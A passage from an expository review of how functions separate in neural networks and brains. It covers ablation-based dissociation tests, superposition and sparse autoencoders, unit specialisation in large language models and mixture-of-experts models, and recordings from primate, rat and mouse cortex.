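3. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, calculate Qh, set one block to zero, convert the result back with Q⁻¹, and let the network continue from there.
4. Measure accuracy on 500 held-out trials of each task.

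Q is a permutation of the units, a rotation, or an invertible map with limited stretching, depending on which of the three levels of modularity applies. Training in step 2 rewards a block only for containing enough information. It doesn't guarantee that the network depends on that block or that the other task can be performed without it.

Saha and colleagues summarise the result in a double dissociation index:

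DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the drops in accuracy on each task when the researchers delete the block meant for it, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops when they delete the other task's block. The index is the smaller of s₁ and s₂ minus the larger of c₁ and c₂, so a one-sided dissociation scores poorly.

In the motion and colour networks, average accuracy was 87.2% on each task before the damage. Deleting the motion block reduced motion accuracy to 50.8% and colour accuracy to 83.6%. Deleting the colour block reduced colour accuracy to 55.8% and motion accuracy to 84.6%. The intended drops are therefore 0.364 and 0.314, and the collateral drops are 0.036 and 0.026. The index calculated from these averages is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278.

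| Tasks | Activation function | Single units | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Anti and DM1 | tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour | tanh | near 0 | near 0 | about 0.27 |

The index can in principle reach 1, but correct guesses keep it lower. Motion and colour decisions have two possible answers, so a network that guesses is right half the time and the index can't go much above 0.37. In Anti and DM1, a response within 36 degrees of the target counts as correct, so a random direction is right a fifth of the time, which limits the index to about 0.8. Relative to these limits, the dissociation is almost complete in the softplus networks and more than half complete in the tanh networks.

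About 30% of the units in the tanh networks looked specialised, meaning that their activity varied at least three times as much in one task as in the other, compared with 74% in the softplus networks. But silencing these tanh units damaged the other task so much that the index was zero. A search for a better grouping of units raised it only to 0.08, while a rotation raised it to 0.37. This causal test supports the suggestion of Driscoll and colleagues, and shows that functions can be separable in a network even when no grouping of its units separates them well.

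The exact scores deserve less weight. Every rotation is also an invertible map, so the best invertible map can't be worse than the best rotation, yet the softplus score falls from 0.73 for rotations to 0.70 for invertible maps. Either the search for Q missed the best solution or the measurement was noisy. A low score at the unit level could also mean the search missed a good grouping. Saha and colleagues also don't state how many networks the Anti and DM1 scores come from.

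### What a flexible map can separate

An invertible map can separate functions that a rotation can't. Suppose two units have activities x and y, function A reads x, and function B reads x + y. When the activity is (3, 2), A receives 3 and B receives 5. Deleting the x direction with a rotation leaves (0, 2), so B's signal falls from 5 to 2. An invertible map can use x and x + y as coordinates. Setting the first to 0 and keeping the second at 5 changes the activity to (0, 5), so A receives 0 and B still receives 5.

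The same method works for any two linear readouts that use different directions, even almost identical ones, but the map distorts the space. A map's condition number is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. In this two-dimensional setting, with readout directions of equal length, it is 2.4 for directions 45 degrees apart, 11 for 10 degrees and 115 for 1 degree. In a network consisting only of two linear readouts, linear modularity would be nearly automatic unless the limit on the condition number were strict.

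Recurrent networks are a harder test because they have to keep computing with the altered activity. Saha and colleagues also ran two controls on the motion and colour networks. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with exactly the same stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets, so flexibility alone doesn't produce the dissociation. Neither control is very demanding, though, because a randomly oriented block is unlikely to contain much that the network needs, and shuffled targets leave nothing useful for the search to find.

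Saha and colleagues chose Anti and DM1 because the two tasks share no computation. For a more informative check, they also paired DM1 with two real tasks that overlap with it. DlyDM1 requires the same comparison across a delay, and CtxDM1 requires it while ignoring a second modality. Even with the most favourable settings for an invertible map, the index for both overlapping pairs was about 0.05 in softplus networks and practically zero in tanh networks.

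These failures show that the method doesn't separate everything, but they also narrow the paper's claim, because the strong dissociation between whole tasks comes from a pair chosen for having nothing in common. A score of zero also doesn't mean that a network has no separable parts. Suppose one part compares stimuli and another remembers them. Deleting the comparison part would harm both DM1 and DlyDM1, while deleting the memory part would harm only DlyDM1. The index would be zero because the parts correspond to processes rather than tasks, much like the motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found.

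The motion and colour result is about contexts, but it doesn't show that the network has separate machinery for each one. Deleting the activity that carries the colour signal would harm colour decisions and spare motion decisions even if everything else were shared, so the dissociation could come from separate factors. Some of the network clearly was shared, since deleting the residual block reduced accuracy on both tasks to about 72%. Because no rotation separated the two tasks, this case counts as modular only under the weakest definition.

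### Pictures and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same three kinds of map to the content and style of pictures. They redrew each of 800 photographs in the style of each of 800 paintings, producing 640,000 training images. They trained Q so that pictures of the same scene had similar activity in one block and pictures in the same style had similar activity in the other. The test set showed each of 100 new scenes in each of 100 new styles, so every picture had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style.

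For each test picture, they found its 99 nearest neighbours within each block. They divided the number of style matches in the style block by the number in the content block, and did the equivalent for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer, the results were:

| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
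| Invertible | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most of the other vision models showed a similar pattern. The main exception was the ResNet family, older convolutional networks in which even invertible maps gave ratios close to 1.

In the language experiment, the two properties were syntax and semantics. A sentence's semantic counterpart was a paraphrase, and its syntactic counterpart had the same grammatical template but different words. Under an invertible map of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the semantic block retrieved the syntactic counterpart about 5% as often as the syntactic block did. The syntactic block retrieved the paraphrase about 21% as often as the semantic block did. With permutations, neither block had any advantage. Two smaller Pythia models gave broadly similar results, except that permutations partly separated the two properties. Saha and colleagues point out that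 paraphrases often share many words, so part of the semantic result may reflect vocabulary rather than meaning.

Two controls suggest that the result of the picture experiment is not an artefact. With shuffled labels, the ratios stayed close to 1. The method also failed, as it should, to separate the content of a picture of a digit from the digit's category, which is impossible because the content determines the category. Still, some of the maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, which in the two-dimensional example would be enough to separate directions about a hundredth of a degree apart, though successful separation did not depend on such extreme values.

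The larger problem is that these experiments involved no damage. The abstract describes content and style, and syntax and semantics, as dissociating under "subspace ablation", but the researchers compared nearest neighbours. They didn't delete a block and test whether the model could still recognise objects or process grammar. They acknowledge this in the discussion and propose behavioural tests as a next step. The same paper's motion direction, which predicted well but mattered little, is a good reason to run them. The vision and language results show that the models represent certain factors in separable subspaces, but not that the models use those subspaces for separate functions. The results also don't concern contexts.

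### When a network learns the same operation twice

Two functions may also be separable because the network has learned one operation twice. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules among a network's weights instead of its units. They argue that two functions can share units but use different weights, because units carry signals between the weights, which do the computing.

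The researchers trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask that kept or removed each weight. They rewarded good performance on one function and penalised the number of weights kept, so the surviving weights formed a small subnetwork for that function. They could then invert the mask to remove only those weights. This tests whether the full network relies on that subnetwork, since a mask might find one that can perform the function but that the full network doesn't use.

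In the first, contextual task, a network received two numbers and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, so the networks had partly specialised. When the feedforward network had only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation regardless of the signal. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more intertwined.

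In the second task, the network had to add two separate pairs of numbers, each with its own inputs and outputs. One adding module could have served both pairs, but the networks learned two:

| Network | Weights removed | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those for pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
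| LSTM | those for pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

This is a clear double dissociation between two copies of the same operation. A double dissociation shows that two behaviours depend on different parts of a network, but not that those parts do different things. The feedforward network processed the pairs in separate passes, so it did not have to do both additions at once.

The result seems to conflict with the shared motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found in many tasks. Inputs and outputs may explain the difference. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depended more on where information entered and left the network than on how similar the operations were. The tasks that shared motifs used the same input and output units, while the two additions did not. Saxe and colleagues found shared hidden layers behind separate input and output channels, but in their networks the experimenters had set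 the gates that routed the information. Csordás and colleagues suggest that this routing is hard for ordinary networks to learn because the same weights must both route and transform the data.

### Modules that a designer builds in

Building separate modules into a network doesn't guarantee separate functions either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman connected two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each and gave each module its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit if not. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

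The researchers controlled how separate the modules were by changing p, the fraction of possible connections between them. A standard measure of structural modularity is then

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

which runs from 0 for fully connected modules to 0.5 for unconnected ones. (This Q is a score, unrelated to the matrix Q of Saha and colleagues.) A value of 0.4 counts as highly modular. It corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, which is far more than one bit requires.

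Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They trained a new classifier to read each digit from each module, silenced one module and measured how well a classifier could still identify each digit, and compared a module's activity across pairs of inputs that shared one digit. Specialisation was weak on all three measures even when Q was above 0.4, then rose sharply as Q neared its maximum. At Q = 0.49, only about six connections remain in each direction.

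Specialisation was stronger with fewer connections or smaller modules, and it disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since knowing one then revealed the other. If both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised when a single one was too small to recognise both digits. These results concern factors, since each module could specialise in one of the two digits. They also come from very small networks, so they show that structural separation can fail to produce specialisation, but they don't show how often this happens.

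Specialisation also changed during a trial. With many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, both modules at first carried information about it, and each shifted towards its own digit once both digits were visible. Béna and Goodman argue that specialisation is better described as varying over time than as a fixed property of a module. A lesion that lasts for a whole trial, like those in the recurrent networks of Saha and colleagues and of Driscoll and colleagues, can't show when during the trial the network needed the deleted part.

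## Shared units in large vision and language models

Most of the networks in the damage tests had a few hundred units and learned a small set of tasks. A language model has hundreds of thousands of hidden units, but its training text may contain even more things worth representing, such as languages, grammatical roles, people and places. Researchers usually call these things "features". If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to several. It is hard to tell whether a feature is also a factor, because nobody knows which variables generate real text or photographs.

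### Three features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave the idea of superposition its current form and demonstrated it in small networks. These networks compress a list of feature values x into a smaller number of hidden units h, then reconstruct the list:

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction, the change in hidden activity when that feature is on. Two units have room for only two orthogonal directions. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, show how to fit in a third, using red, green and blue as the features. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, red is (1, 0), green is (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit then responds to all three colours and the second only to green and blue.

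The cosine of the angle between any two of these directions is −0.5. When red is on at full strength, its own readout receives 1, but the readouts for green and blue each receive −0.5. This unwanted effect is interference. With b set to zero, the ReLU removes it as long as only one colour is on:

| Colours on | Hidden activity | Readouts before the ReLU (red, green, blue) | Readouts after the ReLU |
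|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two colours are on, the network identifies both correctly but at half strength, and when all three are on, it detects none of them. How much this matters depends on how often the colours occur together. If each colour is independently on 5% of the time, 95% of the inputs that contain any colour contain only one. If each is on half the time, that share falls to 43%.

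The ReLU is essential. For a linear network with equally important features, Elhage and colleagues give an error proportional to

Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error from leaving features out, and the second is the error from interference. If red and green each get a unit and blue is dropped, the total error is 1. Keeping all three colours, with their directions 120 degrees apart, gives an error of 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Shortening the directions can reduce this only to 1, so superposition doesn't lower the error in a linear network. With a ReLU and only one colour on at a time, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the error is zero.

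Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden units on five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually on, the networks represented only the two most important ones, along orthogonal directions. When each feature was off 80% of the time, they represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was off 90% of the time, they represented all five, with directions forming a pentagon. The researchers caution that it is very unclear which of these properties carry over to real networks.

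Superposition also limits what a damage test can separate. If an experimenter deletes the red direction from the hidden activity, a green input changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and its readout falls from 1 to 0.75. No invertible map avoids this problem, because two dimensions can't provide a separate block for each of three features. A layer in superposition therefore can't pass even the weakest of Saha and colleagues' modularity tests for all its features at once. Two groups of features could still pass if each group had its own dimensions.

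### Other reasons for mixed units

A shortage of units causes mixing, but units may also be mixed when they are plentiful, either because shared pathways learn faster or because mixing saves energy when some combinations of values never occur.

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a unit can also come to represent two unrelated features by chance. Random starting weights may make one unit respond more strongly than any other to both features, and training can then strengthen both connections. The researchers call this incidental polysemanticity and show that regularisation or noise in the units can produce it.

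A simple calculation estimates how common mixed units might be. With n features and m units, the chance that two given features start with the same strongest unit is 1/m. In a toy model with a penalty on activity, about half of these pairs keep sharing the unit, because it can represent the two features with opposite signs. The expected number of mixed units is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 mixed units in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. However, the toy model receives only one feature at a time, so a shared unit causes no errors. Features that often occur together might not remain in the same unit.

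The remedy for unit sharing depends on its cause. Adding units would remove the need for superposition and make accidental collisions rarer, but sharing would still have a speed advantage. Researchers can't identify the cause from a unit's responses alone, and according to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer stores features in superposition, its units are a poor guide to what it represents. Many researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders to search for the feature directions. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity y and computes a much longer code, ẑ = ReLU(Vy + β), from which it reconstructs y as Θẑ. Training minimises

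‖y − Θẑ‖² + λ Σᵢ |ẑᵢ|

where λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps most code units silent on any one input. Each column of Θ is a candidate feature direction.

In the colour example, each single-colour input produces activity along one of three rays. A sparse autoencoder with one code unit for each ray can reconstruct this activity with a single active code unit. Turning off the code unit for red is also a cleaner intervention than deleting a direction, because the unit is already inactive for green inputs and turning it off doesn't affect them.

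In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) used this method to compare networks that started from different random weights. Their toy networks stored up to 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Even when two networks had learned the same features, their units combined them differently, and almost no unit in one network had a close counterpart in the other. The 16-unit and 32-unit networks looked much more alike when their sparse codes were compared instead of their units. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also looked more alike when compared this way. Two networks can therefore represent many of the same features even when few of their units match.

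Finding separate feature directions does not show that the network's computations are separate. This kind of sparse autoencoder is trained only on a layer's activity, not on how later layers use it. Two features may have different units in the autoencoder's code and still feed the same computation in the next layer. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely changed from their random initial values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

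The code units of a sparse autoencoder can also be mixed. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) presents a theory in which, when features often occur together, the autoencoder merges them or splits one feature among several code units.

### From superposition to interpretable codes

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, combine three areas of theory to explain when mixed activity can yield interpretable features. An earlier preprint, *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025), gives the argument in detail. The argument starts from the observation that a network's activity can be roughly additive. In a vision transformer, the activity for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball was approximately the sum of the activities for separate pictures of each. Activity in ten such examples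 was closer to additive than a baseline, while the pixels showed no such effect.

The framework has three steps:

1. Identifiability theory describes what a classifier learns. If latent variables generate the images in a certain clustered way, and training reaches the lowest possible error, the layer before the readout is a linear function of those variables. Its units may mix them, but only linearly, as in the rotated code.
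2. Compressed sensing describes when the mixture can be undone. If at most K of N features are active at once, a layer needs only about K ln(N/K) units, times a constant, to preserve them. For a million features with 100 active, K ln(N/K) is about 920.
3. Interpretability tests assess the recovered features. In one such test, people have to spot the intruder in a list such as "one, two, three, elephant". The tests stand in for the true features, which are unknown, on the assumption that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture.

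Each step has support, but together they don't provide a guarantee for a real language model. The theorem behind step 1 assumes as many units as latent variables, whereas in superposition there are fewer units than variables. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Step 2 guarantees recovery only when the feature directions are known, but in practice researchers have to learn them. Finding the best sparse code is also a hard search problem, which a sparse autoencoder replaces with one quick calculation. O'Neill, who helped create the framework, and others proved that this shortcut can't achieve optimal recovery. Step 3 depends on what people have in mind. In "apple, orange, android", the intruder is "android" if the topic is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

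A purely additive code loses information about which features belong to the same object. The sum of "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" is the same for a blue triangle with a red square as for a red triangle with a blue square. A unit that responds to blue and triangle in the same object would distinguish them, so nonlinear mixing can preserve this information.

### Testing four known concepts at once

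Researchers often test whether they can find or change one concept in a language model without checking what happens to the others. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested several concepts at once. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could control how often two labels, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then applied sparse autoencoders and linear probes (classifiers trained to detect one known concept) to two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

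Probes identified the concepts better than sparse autoencoders did, at least until the correlation between two concepts reached 0.9. Their scores were steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. One type of sparse autoencoder, the SSAE, learns from differences in activity between pairs of sentences, and its scores held up even at a perfect correlation.

All the sparse autoencoders scored well on the usual disentanglement measures. Most code units carried information about only one concept, although each concept was spread over several units. Probe accuracy typically stopped improving after about ten code units.

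The researchers then tested control. They set the code unit most closely associated with one concept to five times its highest training activity and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts changed. Their selectivity score divides the change in the target concept by the total change in unrelated ones. The average scores were:

| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, correlation 0.9 |
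|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K (a fixed number of active code units) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score below 1 means that the unrelated concepts together changed more than the target, though the target may still have changed more than any one of them. Correlation in the training data had no consistent effect on selectivity. The intervention pushed the code units far beyond their normal range, which may account for some of the side effects.

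Mueller and colleagues also changed two code units at once, and the effect almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98 in every case). The code units therefore didn't interact, yet each still influenced several concepts. This result calls for caution when inferring separate functions from separate subspaces, as has been done for syntax and semantics in GPT-2 XL. The experiment used only four concepts and artificial sentences, so it shows that selective control can fail but not how often.

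### Languages, subjects and kinds of reasoning

Larger studies have tested whether language models use different units for different kinds of work. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) examined six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. They chose these domains because each depends on a different network in the human brain.

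Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers estimated how much the model's answer would change if a unit's activity were swapped between the two problems. To do this, they multiplied the difference in the unit's activity by the sensitivity of the answer to that unit. They then compared the top 0.1% of units for each task.

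Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of these units on average, while tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Two random sets of this size would share at most 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains shared far more units than expected by chance. A clustering algorithm that used only the overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

To test whether the models depended on these units, Han and colleagues replaced the activity of one task's top units with their activity on the alternative problems, then measured accuracy on every other task:

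| Domain of the altered units | Average drop in accuracy, same domain | Average drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Setting the units to zero or to their average value gave similar results. This is strong evidence that some functions depend on different units, even in models that weren't designed with such a division. Han and colleagues point out that language-model training doesn't penalise active units, so saving energy can't explain the separation. They suggest that separate units keep different computations from interfering with each other, but they did not test this.

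Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found that the answer depends on how the inputs are divided. They measured the activity of 939,008 units in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and calculated how much of each unit's average activity came from each of four domains. A unit with no preference would get 25% from each domain.

When the domains were academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, no unit had a share above 60%, but a linear classifier could still identify the subject from the models' activity with over 85% accuracy. When the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, 0.65% to 1.14% of units had a share above 60%, depending on the model.

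Silencing the 2% of units that most favoured one language, or code, raised prediction error in that domain by an average of 1.82 to 3.37 nats more than silencing random units did, and hardly affected the other three domains. An increase of 3.37 nats cuts the probability the model gives to the correct next token (a word or part of a word) to about one twenty-ninth of its previous value. Subjects were only weakly separated. Silencing the units for one subject lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points on that subject and 3 to 8 points on others.

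Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dedicated units form only where the training data are already divided at the level of tokens, as Chinese and English are. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Han and colleagues, whose physical and social reasoning tasks were all in ordinary English. The results may differ because Armstrong and colleagues selected units by average activity, while Han and colleagues selected them by estimated effect on the answer. A unit can be equally active in every subject but determine the answer in only one. The two studies also used different models and domains, so Armstrong and colleagues' evidence does not establish that dedicated units require token-level division.

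### Experts and sparse weights

Some language models have modules by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many groups of units, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. These models resemble the gated networks in the theory of learning speed, except that the router learns its gates during training.

The experts don't necessarily match recognisable domains. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the units inside the experts of six models in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*. They scored each unit by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, taking the router's weighting into account, and selected the top 6.25% in each layer for each kind of text, including chat, mathematics, medicine and code.

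Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of their top units, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains and about 6% for random sets. The units for one domain were spread over many experts, and most experts served several domains. But the experts in which a domain was over-represented held 66–83% of the units selected for that domain alone, although they made up 13–23% of all experts. The router also sent these experts more of that domain's text. Specialisation is clearer in units than in whole experts, which helps explain why some researchers report specialised experts and others don't.

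*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) characterises experts as specialists in narrow operations, such as joining parts of words, more than in broad subjects. The amount of separation between languages varies by model. In *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), 56% of the experts in a Qwen model had a measurable preference for Hebrew or English, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

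Another approach is to make sharing harder by forcing most of a model's weights to zero during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that the smallest set of parts able to perform a simple task was about 16 times smaller in such models than in ordinary models with similar prediction error. Removing those parts severely impaired performance on the task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret many of the remaining weights individually, far more than in an ordinary model. Small circuits are easier to study, but they can still overlap, so only a double dissociation would show that two of them are separate.

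### The choice of concepts

Researchers know the features in a toy model because they created them, but in a trained language model they choose the labels, and different labels can lead to different conclusions about the same units. When Armstrong and colleagues silenced the "code" units, accuracy on school mathematics problems written in English fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they silenced random units. These may be code units that also help with mathematics, or units for some kind of stepwise reasoning that is common in code. They count as mixed under the first description and pure under the second. Tye and colleagues' praise neuron can also be classified either way, depending on how it is described.

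Input format also affects which units are identified. Zhou and colleagues compared units for the same subject or language in free text and in multiple-choice questions. The two sets overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Units that seem selective for a subject may therefore be responding partly to format. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a similar problem with words. A unit that responds to both riverbanks and financial banks may seem to mix unrelated concepts when it is only detecting the word "bank".

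These studies also leave largely open whether models form separate modules for different contexts, because the languages, subjects and reasoning tasks they compare all differ in their inputs. A unit that is active only for Chinese may be detecting Chinese characters. A closer test would give a model the same sentence with conflicting instructions, then check whether damaging one set of units impairs its response to only one instruction.

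## Recordings from animal and human brains

Brains learn under constraints that can't be switched off, because neurons can't fire at negative rates and every spike uses energy. In an artificial network, a programmer decides whether to penalise activity.

Recordings from brains also have limits that experiments on artificial networks avoid. An experimenter can silence any unit in a model and repeat exactly the same trial, whereas most recordings show only which variables a neuron's activity correlates with. Recordings also can't reveal selectivity for a variable that the experiment didn't vary, so testing a cell only with colours can't show whether it mixes colour and shape. Mixing may also depend on which combinations of variables the animal encounters, as the entorhinal recordings of space and reward suggested.

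### Monkeys that remembered two objects

In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues reported recordings from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember both objects and their order. It then either judged whether a second sequence matched the first or picked out the objects in the right order. The twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

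There are 2²⁴ ways to label 24 conditions "yes" or "no". Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of these labelings a linear readout of the neurons could produce, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimension of the activity. The estimate came close to the maximum of 24 while the monkeys held both objects in memory.

The dimension fell when the monkeys made mistakes, but a decoder could still identify the objects about as well as on correct trials. The drop in dimension was mainly in the nonlinear part of the mixing. In The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*, the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano credits the study with teaching her the value of looking at whole populations of neurons.

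The fall in dimension on error trials is this study's strongest evidence linking nonlinear mixing to behaviour, but it is only a correlation. A lapse of attention could both lower the dimension and cause the mistake. Showing that the monkeys needed the extra dimensions would require removing them while leaving the rest of the activity intact, as Saha and colleagues did with blocks of activity in their networks.

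Miller and Fusi (2013), who both worked on the study, wrote in a commentary that specialised neurons are easier to find in primary sensory and motor cortex, or for especially important things such as faces. They argued that single neurons at higher levels carry unrelated kinds of information. Their example was the lateral intraparietal area, which many neuroscientists regard as specialised for visual space. The same neurons there distinguished categories of motion and, independently, categories of shape.

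### Rats with and without neuron categories

Mixed neurons can still form groups, each with its own characteristic mixture. Two studies of rats tested for such groups and reached opposite conclusions.

In 2014, David Raposo and colleagues recorded from the posterior parietal cortex while rats judged whether flashes, clicks or both came at a fast or slow rate. They treated each neuron's responses as a direction in a space of response features and measured the angles between each neuron and its nearest neighbours. If neurons formed categories, these angles would be smaller than in a randomly generated population. The angles were not smaller, so they called the population category-free. The population's activity also varied along different directions while the rats were deciding and while they were moving. The same neurons therefore kept the two stages at least partly separate, which resembles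 subspace modularity.

In 2019, Junya Hirokawa and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex while rats chose between two ports according to a mixture of odours. The difficulty of the mixture and the rewards at the ports varied. Using a clustering analysis, they found distinct groups of neurons, each with a response profile that matched a single variable in a model of the rats' choices, such as confidence. Neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions, carried one variable, the overall value of the choice.

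These results don't directly contradict each other, because the brain regions, tasks and variables all differed. A neuron that responds only to confidence can also count as either pure or mixed, like Tye and colleagues' praise neuron, because confidence depends on both the odour and the choice.

### Forty-three regions of mouse cortex

A fairer comparison would use one task and one analysis for many regions. Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, using public recordings from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members train mice on a shared task. They analysed 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions in the first version of the preprint, and more than 14,000 neurons in later versions.

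In the task, a stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen and the mouse turns a wheel to move it to the centre. A correct turn earns water. In some blocks of trials, 80% of the stimuli appear on the left, and in others 80% appear on the right.

For each neuron, the researchers fitted a regression with eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. Adding up each variable's effect over the trial gave every neuron a profile of eight numbers. They then tested for clusters in each region:

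1. A standard algorithm, k-means, divides the profiles into clusters.
2. A silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are. For each neuron it is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to neurons in the same cluster and b is the distance to the nearest other cluster.
3. The researchers generate artificial profiles from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.
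4. They repeat the first two steps on many such clouds and compare the scores.

The comparison is necessary because k-means divides any data into clusters, even a featureless cloud. If a is 1, the score is 0.67 when b is 3 and 0.17 when b is 1.2, but neither number means much until we know what a single cloud would score. The covariance should also match, because if neurons that respond strongly to the choice also tend to respond strongly to the wheel, the cloud is elongated, and k-means can split it into well-separated clusters even though it has no gaps.

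Real neurons scored higher than the artificial ones in only a few regions, all primary sensory areas. This partly fits what Miller and Fusi wrote, although they also expected specialisation in motor cortex.

Clusters did appear when the researchers pooled neurons from different regions. Regions with stronger anatomical connections had more similar average profiles (a rank correlation of 0.45). Posani told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that the pattern resembles a map of voters' opinions, with clear clusters from a distance and a mixture of views close up. The cortex can therefore look modular or mixed, depending on the scale of analysis.

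### From clusters to separability

Clusters of neurons with similar responses limit the dimension of a population's activity. If 300 neurons form three groups, and the neurons within each group have responses that differ only in strength, the population's activity spans at most three directions. Posani and colleagues worked out this relation for looser clusters and predicted that regions with more clustering would have lower-dimensional activity. The data matched this prediction, and the dimension rose from sensory regions to those involved in cognition.

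This measure of dimension depends on how the variance is spread over directions. The researchers also used shattering dimensionality, the number of ways a linear readout can divide the conditions into two sets. This number was above 90% of its maximum in every region, including those with clusters.

The phrase "always high-dimensional" in the first version's title was therefore true of one measure and misleading about the other. By April 2026, the abstract of a talk listed by CNRS, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy* (2026), made the more precise claim that separability is maximal in all regions "when accounting for information that is actually encoded in each area". *Nature* published the paper on 15 July 2026. Its title, as given in *The Brain as a Network of Meaning* (Association for Contextual Behavioral Science, 2026), also has "highly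 separable" in place of "always high-dimensional".

Separability is maximal only relative to the information a region encodes. Eight conditions can be divided into two equal sets in 35 ways. If a region's activity distinguishes only four of them, there are three ways, and if it distinguishes only two, there is one. A region that encodes a single yes-or-no variable would therefore have maximal separability too. The result means that regions rarely restrict how a readout can combine the distinctions they make, but some regions may make far fewer distinctions than others.

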